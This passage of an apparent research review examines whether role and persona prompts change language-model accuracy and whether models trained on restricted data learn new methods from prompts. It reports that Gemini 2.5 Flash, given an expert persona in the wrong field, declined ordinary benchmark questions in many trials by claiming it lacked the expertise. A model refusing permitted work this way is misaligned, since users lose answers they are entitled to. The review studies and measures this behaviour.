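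Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported some of the largest gains in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a role, such as an excellent maths teacher, added a reply in which the model accepted the role, and then asked the question. Accuracy rose from 53.5% to 63.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, and from 23.8% to 84.2% on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words.

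The gains were concentrated in three of the 12 tasks, where ChatGPT did not write out its reasoning by default. The role raised accuracy by an average of 41 points on those three tasks and 3 points on the other nine, where ChatGPT already wrote out its reasoning. Kong and colleagues conclude that role-play implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning. This makes the expertise itself less important. In one of the three tasks, predicting how a coin lands after a series of flips, the assigned role was the coin, and on two of the three, "Let's think step by step" worked better than the role.

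The AQuA result is harder to explain this way, because ChatGPT already reasoned in steps on that benchmark and the step-by-step instruction added only 0.4 points. But Kong and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand for each type of task and chose the model's most fitting reply to the role, so the result shows the effect of a carefully prepared role rather than a typical one.

*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski et al., 2023) tested models playing people of different ages in a game where the player has to discover the payoffs of two options. The models' exploration changed with the age they played, in stages similar to those seen in humans. In a separate test, models answered questions better when playing an expert in the question's subject than when playing an expert in another subject. But according to a later review by Luz de Araujo,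 Röttger and colleagues, the study had no condition without a persona. The difference could therefore mean that the right expert persona improved performance, that the wrong one hurt it, or both.

Personas that don't mention ability can also lower accuracy. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas, many defined by social group, and tested their reasoning on 24 datasets. Some personas lowered scores substantially. Sometimes the model declined to answer and cited its persona, and sometimes it gave worse answers with no visible sign of bias. Prompts meant to prevent the bias did not work well enough. The conditioning account predicts some harm of this kind, because a model that imitates people as its training text portrays them will also imitate stereotypes.

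In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on nine open models from four families. They used 2,410 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. No role significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without one, and most made no significant difference. A few, such as "ecologist" for a Mistral model, lowered accuracy. Roles from the question's field did slightly better than others.

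Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise significantly if one could pick the best role for each question. Some of that gain must come from lucky guesses, as with pass@k, because the model gets 162 tries at a four-option question, so the gain is not clear evidence of latent ability. Their methods for predicting the best role often did no better than choosing at random, which also suggests that the gain was largely luck.

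### World-class experts, laypeople and toddlers

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, tested the practice of giving a model an expert persona, which several AI developers recommend. They used two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. The other set was 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

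The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Basil and colleagues ran each question 25 times under each prompt, for a total of 4,950 runs per prompt and model on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro. There were 12 conditions:

- One baseline had no added role.
- Eight roles described a world-class expert in physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, maths, economics or history.
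- One role was "a layperson with no special training in this subject".
- One was a young child who sometimes mixes things up.
- One was a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

Basil and colleagues compared the expert roles with the standard GPQA system prompt, which already gives the model something of a role by calling it "a very intelligent assistant". The two child roles state an age and also describe someone who gets things wrong.

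On GPQA, no expert role significantly raised accuracy on any model, even when the expert's field matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). All three novice roles lowered accuracy on o4-mini, and the toddler role also lowered it on GPT-4o.

On MMLU-Pro, Basil and colleagues found no significant gain from expert roles on five of the six models, and nine significant losses. On the sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, five expert roles improved the score modestly, with the engineer role adding 8.9 points (interval 3.3 to 14.8, p = 0.002), while the toddler and layperson roles lowered it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no significant gains.

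The gains may be due to chance. Eleven roles, six models and two benchmarks give up to 132 comparisons with a baseline, for which the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004, well below the p-values of 0.005 and 0.002. The five gains on one model were all measured against the same baseline, so a baseline that was low by chance could have produced all five. The nine losses are harder to attribute to chance, because if no role had any effect, 55 comparisons on five models would produce only one or two significant losses on average.

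The title's claim that expert personas "don't improve factual accuracy" is also a little too strong. The confidence interval for the engineer persona extends about 6 points on either side of the estimate. If the other comparisons were about as precise, the trial would usually have missed a true gain of 3 points. The results still make large, general gains unlikely.

Basil and colleagues also report that a role could greatly raise or lower accuracy on a single question, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average. Some losses came from refusals. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, typically claiming that it lacked the relevant expertise. If refusals count as wrong answers, refusing at that rate would lower a model's accuracy from 80% to 46% without any change in its knowledge.

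Basil and colleagues tested three novice roles on six models using GPQA, and they name only four of the 18 combinations as having significant losses, three of them on o4-mini. Most of the models apparently answered PhD-level science questions about as well as usual even when told to play a toddler. This is a problem for the pure form of the conditioning account, since text written by a real four-year-old would not contain the answers. The models may have adopted the role only superficially.

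### Favourite colours and levels of education

Small gains become visible with larger samples of questions. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks totalling 21,575 questions. It proposed three standards for a well-behaved model. An expert role should never do worse than no role, irrelevant details should make no difference, and relevant attributes such as education should have effects in the expected order.

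Most models came close to the first standard. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the effect was positive or not significant in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving significantly on 37% of tasks when it played an expert whose field matched the question fairly closely. With very specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B did worse on 22% of tasks and better on half as many. Expert roles tended to help or make no difference in history, but to harm or make no difference in physics and engineering.

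In a regression across all models and tasks, simple roles such as "an expert in math" had a positive effect too small to be significant. The significant gains came from roles that another model wrote after reading the question. For a question on ancient Crete, the role might be an expert in Minoan civilisation. Such a role identifies the topic and may hint at the method or even the answer, so some of the gain could come from that information. A fair control would state the same topic without a role, as in "This question is about Minoan civilisation".

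The models did much worse on the second standard. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave them one of 12 first names or one of six favourite colours. For each task, they compared the worst result from any name or colour with the result without a persona. Some scores fell by almost 30 points. Irrelevant details had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and the effect was usually harmful. The largest models were no more robust than the others.

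Taking the worst of 12 names exaggerates the problem. Even if names had no effect, each would have a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly harmful, and the chance that at least one of the 12 did so could be as high as 26%. But chance alone can't explain effects on 59% of tasks. The average loss was also significant in the regression, which used all the names and colours. The loss of almost 30 points is real, but the typical loss from a name or colour is much smaller.

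Roles with more education generally scored higher, as expected. The roles ran from "uneducated" through primary, middle and high school to college and graduate level, and each step up added an average of 0.7 points. That implies a difference of 3.5 points between the lowest and highest levels, although the graduate role did not quite fit the order. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the order on more than half of tasks, but the Qwen models mostly did not.

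### Losses on exam questions

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, offer a general explanation for the mixed results. They argue that expert roles help with abilities models acquire in post-training, such as tone, format and refusing harmful requests, but interfere with knowledge acquired in pretraining. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. On one test, giving a model the role of "safety monitor" raised the share of harmful requests it refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

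The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, apart from one that combines several smaller networks. The next table gives MMLU accuracy for five of them. "R1" marks reasoning models trained on the output of a larger model. The middle column shows the average accuracy across 12 roles, including a critic and a safety monitor.

| Model | No role | Average of 12 roles | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
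| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

In every model, a matched expert role did worse than no role and scored within about 3 points of an average role. Most of the harm therefore came from assigning any role at all.

The largest losses probably do not reflect lost access to knowledge. With an expert role, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing should score about 25%. A lower score suggests that the model often failed to give an answer the scoring program could recognise, or favoured a particular letter. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role puts the model into a mode for following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they did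 not test this directly.

The benefits were also less consistent than claimed. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a judge model scores out of 10, expert roles improved answers in five of eight categories in the main comparison but lowered scores for coding, maths and the humanities. On Mistral-7B, matched expert roles lowered scores in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, and the average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. In one example, Mistral correctly gave the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. As a maths expert, it counted nine outcomes with a total below 3, when there is only one.

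Almost any role improved the reasoning models' answers to reasoning, coding and science questions in MT-Bench, and expert roles did no better than random ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer prompt, which seems to have strengthened the models' tendency to reason at length.

### Deeper answers and missed instructions

People mostly use roles when asking for advice, explanations or documents, which don't have one right answer as exam questions do. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, tested this kind of use with 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with a more detailed role that a search system chose from a list. In one version, a second model made the final choice of role. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being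 told which prompt produced them.

| Quality | No role | General expert | Role chosen by search and a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of six qualities | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

Roles made the answers sound more expert but also made them less clear, and accuracy hardly changed. When people asked for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain, the detailed role scored slightly higher than no role (4.40 vs. 4.38). For explanations, such as how higher interest rates reduce inflation, it scored lower (4.32 vs. 4.44). The detailed roles also produced longer answers with more caveats and technical terms, which a judge model may rate as deeper than they are.

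Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem more thoroughly in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real conversations in which users had assigned a role, then made a second version of each request without the role. Both versions included the same checkable instructions, such as using exactly eight sentences or avoiding commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. A judge model scored depth from 1 to 5, and a program checked whether the tested model had followed every instruction. The table shows five of the eight models.

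| Model | Depth, no role | Depth, role | Instructions followed, no role | Instructions followed, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

The three smaller Qwen3.5 models gained about as much depth as the largest. In one case, a user asked for code to predict sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in patients with brain or spinal injuries. The plain request produced a generic prediction program. With "as a data scientist" added, the answer accounted for how rare sepsis was in the data and warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2.

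The gain in depth remained when Ji and colleagues compared answers of similar length, so longer answers don't fully explain it. Judges from three other model families also preferred the depth of the role answers, and human scorers agreed with the main judge about as well as they agreed with one another. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained no depth, and its scores for correctness and for producing complete, usable work fell slightly. The effect on correctness is uncertain for the other models, because whether it rose or fell depended on which model did the judging.

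The role answers contained slightly more unsupported specifics, meaning statistics, citations or names with no stated source. In the largest Qwen model, 7.3% of role answers contained them. Statistics made up a third of these cases, and named people or institutions another quarter. Answer length accounted for most of the difference between role and no-role answers, so the role does not seem to make each sentence less reliable. Ji and colleagues did not check whether the unsupported claims were false.

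Instruction following dropped much more, by 17 to 30 points across all eight models, regardless of length. Models kept to the outer format of an answer fairly well but often broke rules about its content. Scores fell from between 75% and 89% without a role to between 52% and 60% with one, for models ranging from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to GPT-5.4. Such different models would not normally fail at almost the same rate, so something about how the role versions were written may have contributed to the drop.

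### Whether roles lower accuracy more than they raise it

The trials by Basil and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues suggest that roles lower accuracy more reliably than they raise it. The most extensive evidence to the contrary is in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested expert roles combined with step-by-step reasoning on 20 models and seven benchmarks. In about two-thirds of cases, the expert prompt beat both the plain question and the question with "Let's think step by step" added.

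That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because Khan and colleagues report only the best role prompt in each case. Most of the open models had two roles, each tried in three positions in the prompt, giving six chances to beat two baselines. If roles made no difference and all eight scores varied randomly and independently, one of the six role prompts would score highest 75% of the time. The actual chance rate would be lower because the six prompts resemble one another, but chance could produce a success rate of roughly two-thirds.

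The largest gain, 44 points, also has a likely explanation other than expertise. On AQuA, Gemma3-12B scored 23.2% with the step-by-step instruction and 67.3% with an expert role. Guessing among the five options would score about 20%, yet the older and smaller Gemma2-9B scored 52.0% with the same step-by-step instruction. The scoring program took the first letter in the output that looked like an answer, so the role may have changed only where the answer appeared.

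Khan and colleagues also replaced "expert" with "amateur" in prompts for six models on three benchmarks. Accuracy fell in all 18 cases, by an average of 4.5%. But replacing "expert" with "top", a near-synonym, also lowered accuracy, by an average of 2.6%. More than half of the apparent harm from "amateur" may therefore come from comparing it with a prompt that they had chosen for its high score. The remaining difference of about 2% is in the direction the conditioning account predicts.

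Some stranger personas lowered scores far more. With a poet persona, GPT-4o-mini scored 20.1% on AQuA instead of 78.7%, and Gemma2-9B scored 3.9%, far below the 20% it could get by guessing. The scoring program probably could not find answers in the verse. A politician persona slightly outscored the best expert persona on algebra in two OpenAI models.

A novice role can lower accuracy, but so can a name, a favourite colour or a role as a poet, none of which implies ignorance of algebra. There are more ways to worsen a model's answers than to improve them, so roles would tend to do more harm than good even if what they imply about knowledge had no effect. A trial therefore has to compare a novice role with irrelevant roles, as well as with no role, to show that it lowers accuracy because it suggests ignorance.

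In the trial by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, accuracy mostly rose with the education level of the role, but by less than one point per level. All the education roles had nearly the same wording, so distraction is unlikely to explain the differences between them. This is the best available evidence on whether models respond to what a role implies about knowledge. They seem to, but the effect is small compared with the losses that refusals and unreadable answers can cause.

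### Three explanations for the missing expert gain

One possible reason expert roles rarely help on fact-based tests is that post-trained models already answer as experts by default. By the expert-speaker arithmetic, an expert role would then raise accuracy only a little, while a novice role could lower it a lot. All the trials described here used post-trained models, so they cannot rule this out. The trial by Hu and colleagues gives the idea slight support. When they left Llama-3.1-8B's system prompt empty instead of using the default, accuracy on MMLU fell from 68.4% to 64.0%, so the default prompt may have been helping already. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by only 0.4 points.

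But this explanation also suggests that expert personas should help weaker models more, since their default answers are presumably less expert. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that expert personas tailored to the question helped larger models more. Smaller models may simply have less knowledge for a persona to bring out, so this finding does not rule out the explanation.

A second possibility is that roles change only the style of an answer. The near-constant accuracy scores in the trial by Xiao and colleagues support this, as do the gains in depth and losses in clarity. But a change in style alone would not explain why novice roles affect multiple-choice accuracy, or why a role's education level matters. Style can still affect accuracy indirectly, because a model that writes like a toddler may reason less before answering. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models answer without a role,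 then revise the answer in character. For the two largest models, this made irrelevant details less harmful, which suggests that at least some of the harm occurs while the model is working out its answer.

Researchers could isolate the effect of style by measuring the probability that a model gives to each answer option before it writes any reasoning. If a novice persona lowers accuracy only when the model writes out its reasoning, the persona is acting through that text. If the persona also lowers the probability of the right option before any reasoning is written, it has changed more than style. Measuring persona directions inside the network could provide a further check.

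The third possibility is that expert roles help, but multiple-choice tests don't measure the benefit. The data scientist role helped the model decide which considerations mattered in the sepsis question, and a test that lists the options removes the need for that decision. Ji and colleagues found that expert roles produced deeper answers, which makes this explanation more plausible. But judges scored the depth of those answers, not whether acting on them would have led to better results.

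A better test would use open-ended tasks with checkable results, such as programs that have to run or diagnoses of cases with known outcomes. It should also include a control prompt that asks for expert qualities, such as considering exceptions and trade-offs, without assigning a role. If the control worked as well as the role, the role would be just a short way of stating what the user wants. That result would favour the elicitation account.

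The first and third explanations are compatible, and together they fit the trials better than style alone. A model that already recalls facts as well as it can might still need a prompt to give a specialist's answer instead of a general one. To test the first explanation, researchers could give the same expert role to a base model and to its post-trained version. A ten-point gain in the base model and none in the post-trained one would support the idea that post-training already makes the model answer as an expert by default. If neither improved, the role might do little for accuracy in any model, or the base model might follow a claim of world-class expertise with a wrong answer because such boasts often precede wrong answers. Replacing the claim with the opening of a real physics textbook would help distinguish these two possibilities.

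## Models trained on deliberately limited data

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would show what post-training changed, but not what the base model had already learned from its training text. A model trained on the web has processed uncatalogued quantities of textbooks, exam papers and code. If it solves a new kind of problem after three examples, the examples may have taught it the method or brought out one that its training text explained many times. Kossen and colleagues avoided this problem by testing models on private messages. Other researchers have restricted the training data instead, so that they know roughly what a model can't have learned before it sees a prompt.

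### A training corpus that stops at Grade 5

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 5 billion weights on text suited to American primary schools (up to Grade 5). They started with a large collection of educational web pages and discarded those in which more than 5% of the words are usually learned after age 12. They then used classifiers to estimate the grade level of the remaining pages. They also removed pages with advanced notation, such as integrals, or terms typical of higher grades. The final corpus contained 88 billion tokens.

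The strict filter let through 2.48% of a separate set of 6,000 passages for older readers, and only three of those contained ideas from beyond primary school. In another test, it also rejected about 65% of genuine primary-school passages. The finished model describes gravity as "the force that pulls everything down" and Schrödinger's cat as a cat with two faces.

Li and colleagues also trained a second model of the same size in the same way, but on unfiltered pages. They tested both models on MathCAMPS, a set of synthetic maths questions that each match one item in the American school curriculum. The two scored about the same on questions up to Grade 5, and LittleLearner fell further behind as the grade level rose.

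They then gave a post-trained version of LittleLearner three solved problems for each category of question. The table shows its accuracy and average answer length with solutions in different styles.

| Examples in the prompt | Up to Grade 5 | Above Grade 5 | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% | 352 characters |
| Solutions in ordinary prose | 36.8% | 5.9% | 374 characters |
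| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% | 99 characters |
| Final answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% | 41 characters |

The best examples raised scores by 2.8 points on questions within the curriculum and did not raise them on questions beyond it. The answers took on the style of the examples, which greatly hurt performance when that style was terse. Correct examples without any working cut the share of primary-school questions that LittleLearner solved from a third to less than a tenth. As Reynolds and McDonell pointed out about GPT-3, a model that writes only a final answer has no room for intermediate steps.

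Li and colleagues also replaced the examples with a short explanation of the method. One explanation worked through the long division of 3,432 by 12 step by step. The explanations did not change the model's answers or its accuracy.

### Whether LittleLearner had more ability to bring out

A model that scores poorly on the harder questions might still have a latent ability to solve them, so Li and colleagues gave both models 1,024 attempts at each question. LittleLearner still solved far fewer Grade 8 questions than its twin. (The figure is less than half as many in the paper's main text and about two-thirds in its appendix.) Both models' scores had almost stopped rising after about 100 attempts. Li and colleagues take this plateau as the limit of what LittleLearner's training supports. They are probably right, although the pictures of altered animals showed that examples can bring out answers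 that had almost no chance of appearing without them.

The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. One version of LittleLearner practised on questions up to Grade 5 and another on unfiltered questions. Both improved within the curriculum but only modestly beyond it, and the choice of questions made no difference. The twin model trained on unfiltered data gained considerably more on the harder questions.

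The elicitation account predicts this pattern, since the twin had more existing ability for reinforcement learning to strengthen. But the method can only strengthen successes that already occur. Li and colleagues regularly updated the practice set to keep problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, which excluded any problem it failed all 16 times. The result therefore suggests that LittleLearner had little ability in advanced maths to strengthen, not that it could not acquire any.

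The test with examples is harder to interpret. The appendix describes handwritten solutions for 43 curriculum items, all from Grade 5 or below, so it is unclear whether the harder questions came with examples of the same kind. If Grade 8 questions followed examples of primary-school arithmetic, the null result is very weak evidence about learning from a prompt. This is less of a problem for the explanations, because the one on long division belongs to Grade 6.

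The small gain within the curriculum is another reason for caution. LittleLearner got two-thirds of the primary-school questions wrong, so it had plenty of room to improve, but the examples hardly helped. It may be bad at using examples of any kind. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learning may be weaker in a model with 5 billion weights than in the largest models. They report the test only for LittleLearner, not for the twin. If the twin improved on Grade 8 questions after the same three examples, that would rule out a general inability to use examples at this size as the reason LittleLearner did not improve.

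### Python examples and text from before 1931

Another way to limit what a model knows is to train it only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. This text predates both electronic computers and Python, a programming language from the 1990s.

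Levine and colleagues tested a series of such models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI introduced to test Codex. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by a new problem. The metric was pass@100, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. They compared each model with a modern one of the same design, trained on web text that included code.

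The models trained on old text did far worse than their counterparts, but they solved some problems, and their scores rose slowly with scale. All the correct programs were either simple one-liners, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

The best of them decodes a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that reverses this. If the letters from a to z have positions p from 0 to 25, the encoder computes

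E(p) = (p + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26, so that letters near the end wrap round to the beginning. The letter y, at position 24, becomes 29 mod 26 = 3, which is d. The model copied the encoder and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign:

D(p) = (p − 5) mod 26.

This turns d back into y, because 3 − 5 = −2, and Python evaluates −2 mod 26 as 24. Levine and colleagues say this success "suggests an understanding of inverse functions".

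It might, but under this scoring method the model could plausibly have succeeded by luck. The encoder contains four arithmetic operators. If a model copied the encoder each time and randomly replaced one operator with one of three others, only one of the 12 possible programs would decode the message, but the model would find it at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − (11/12)¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. Even if only one attempt in 20 contained a change of this kind, the chance would be 34%. To rule out luck, we would need to know how often the model made the right change compared with the wrong ones, which pass@100 doesn't measure.

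The prompt supplied the code, but if the model did choose the minus sign for a reason, it probably learned in training that decoding undoes encoding. People were writing about ciphers long before 1931, and arithmetic books explain that subtraction reverses addition.

Such models can still be contaminated by later text, although Levine and colleagues call them free of contamination "by construction". The 13-billion-weight model has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get into the corpus through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes to old books. Neither is a likely source of Python, so leaks probably don't explain the programs.

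The gap between the models and their modern twins reflects transcription errors as well as differences in knowledge about code. Software transcribed the old text from printed pages and made many mistakes. In controlled tests, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

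Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, which would help show whether the slow improvement continues. *Chronologic* (2026) has since tested how well talkie represents the past, but not how well it programs. Researchers could also repeat the Python test on other models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B, a family of 4-billion-weight models with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on English text from before 1913.

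### Learning functions that training did not contain

Researchers have the most control when they generate all the training data themselves. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with only 9.5 million weights on sequences of numbers. Each sequence came from a different linear function,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀,

with 20 coefficients w drawn at random. The sequence listed inputs and their outputs, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it.

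For example, if a function has two coefficients, with f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = −2, the coefficients must be 3 and −2, so f(2, 1) = 2 · 3 + 1 · (−2) = 4. With 20 coefficients, 20 examples are normally enough to determine the function exactly, and least squares, the standard method for fitting a line to data, then makes no error.

Garg and colleagues tested the network on new functions and measured its squared error on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The network could not have achieved this by finding the most similar of the 32 million functions it had trained on, because the best match would have given an error of about 0.2. When the network trained on only 10,000 functions, the best match would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network did almost as well as before.

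The network had therefore learned a method for working out coefficients from examples, though not a fully general one. Tripling the size of the inputs raised the error after 40 examples to 0.58, but would not have affected least squares. The error was only 0.004 when the example inputs all had one pattern of plus and minus signs and the final input had another.

Garg and colleagues also trained transformers on more complex functions. One transformer trained on the outputs of small neural networks could also learn linear functions, reaching an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. This goes a little further beyond the training data, although those small networks can compute linear functions as a special case.

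### How many training tasks a network needs

By contrast, the GINC networks of Xie and colleagues trained on only five concepts and failed on new ones. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks directly. They used linear functions with eight coefficients, added random noise to the outputs and gave the network up to 16 examples.

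They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The first assumes that the function must be one of the M functions in the training set. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of the memorised ones,

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, where pᵢ ∝ exp[−(1/2σ²) Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)²].

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and a memorised function gets more weight the better it fits the examples. The second predictor, ridge regression, allows for any coefficients, though it considers small ones more likely:

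ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X contains the example inputs, y the outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose, for example, that training contained only f(x) = x and f(x) = 3x, but the examples are f(1) = 4 and f(2) = 8, drawn from f(x) = 4x, and σ² is 0.25. The memorising predictor settles on 3x, which fits better than x, and predicts f(3) = 9. More examples would not correct this error. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as (1 · 4 + 2 · 8) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 3.81 and predicts 11.4, which gets closer to the true answer of 12 as examples are added.

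Networks that trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new functions. As the number of functions grew, the networks' performance on new functions approached that of ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor's did. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 functions, extra training on the same functions eventually made a network more like the memorising predictor. Above it, extra training made the network more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given it a lower training error.

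If a Bayesian predictor's prior covers only the training functions, every other function has a prior probability of zero, and no prompt can raise it. The networks with varied training behaved as if they had a broader prior, matching a Bayesian predictor that expects any linear function. Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour "non-Bayesian", which is accurate only relative to the prior limited to the training functions.

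Their phrase "fundamentally new tasks" is also rather strong. The functions were new, but they were all linear, with the same number of coefficients and the same kind of noise as in training.

### When memorising takes over

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why a network would generalise at all when memorising gives a lower training error. They studied linear functions, a classification task and a task in which the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In all three, networks behaved mostly like one of two predictors, a memorising one (M) and a generalising one (G), or like a blend of both. The log odds of M over G are

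η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK^β.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the training error is with M, and ΔK^β is a penalty for the greater complexity of M, which has to store every task. The other symbols are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. The first term has the same form as the evidence term in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, but there N was the number of examples in the prompt.

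Early in training, N is small and the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. As training continues, the advantage of memorising accumulates and can eventually outweigh the penalty. Setting η to zero gives the point at which the network switches:

N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, doubling the penalty makes the switch take four times as long. More training tasks increase the penalty, because there is more to store. They also reduce the benefit of memorising, because a long enough list of functions covers the possibilities almost as well as a general rule. A network trained on a wide variety of tasks might therefore never switch in practice.

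The formula has only three fitted constants, but it predicted the networks' outputs closely. For linear functions, its average R² (the share of the variation it accounts for) was 0.97. The tests used tasks from the training set, so they do not show that the formula predicts performance on new tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós and colleagues about the threshold. In the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks moved slowly towards memorising, so the apparent threshold may only be the point where the change becomes too slow to notice. Raventós and colleagues had trained some small networks for four times as long and still found the same threshold. But those networks learned linear functions rather than the urn task, and no finite amount of training can rule out a very slow change.

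All these networks trained on sequences of numbers or simple symbols. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) extends the approach to language with a network trained only on artificial sequences whose statistics resemble those of text. According to the paper, the network infers the structure of natural language from its context alone. If that result holds, a prompt can supply more than a few coefficients, although learning the regularities of a language still falls far short of learning algebra.

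### Why small networks succeed where LittleLearner fails

Size alone can't explain the difference, because the network that learned linear functions had about 500 times fewer weights than LittleLearner. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, wider networks were more likely to memorise. Size did help models trained on old text to write Python, and web-trained models to follow flipped and meaningless labels. It may matter more for language, where a model has to identify what the examples have in common before it can learn from them. Training larger versions of LittleLearner would test this. Li and colleagues trained three sizes, from 0.6 to 5 billion weights. The larger ones did better up to Grade 5 and slightly better at Grades 6 and 7, but not at Grade 8.

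The number of examples is a more plausible explanation. Garg and colleagues gave their network up to 40 examples, and 20 were enough to determine the function. Three solved problems can't determine a method, because many procedures fit any three answers, although written steps narrow them down. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the first few examples can also appear to have no effect when a behaviour starts out improbable. Li and colleagues tested only one number of examples per category, so their results don't show whether LittleLearner's accuracy would have started to rise after 10 or 50.

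The networks also differed in how much practice they had with examples. Those trained on functions saw only lists of examples, millions of times over, and were rewarded for using each list to predict the next output. LittleLearner trained mostly on ordinary web pages, where lists of solved problems are much less common. In Raventós and colleagues' terms, we don't know how many tasks a corpus of web pages contains, or whether filtering it down to primary-school material leaves too few.

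The most important difference is probably what was new to each model. The small networks had to find new functions, but by the same method that every training sequence had required. A Grade 8 question may need a method that LittleLearner has never used. The Python results fall in between, because the language was new but the correct programs required little more than copying a pattern and applying familiar arithmetic.

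### Whether recombining known operations counts as learning

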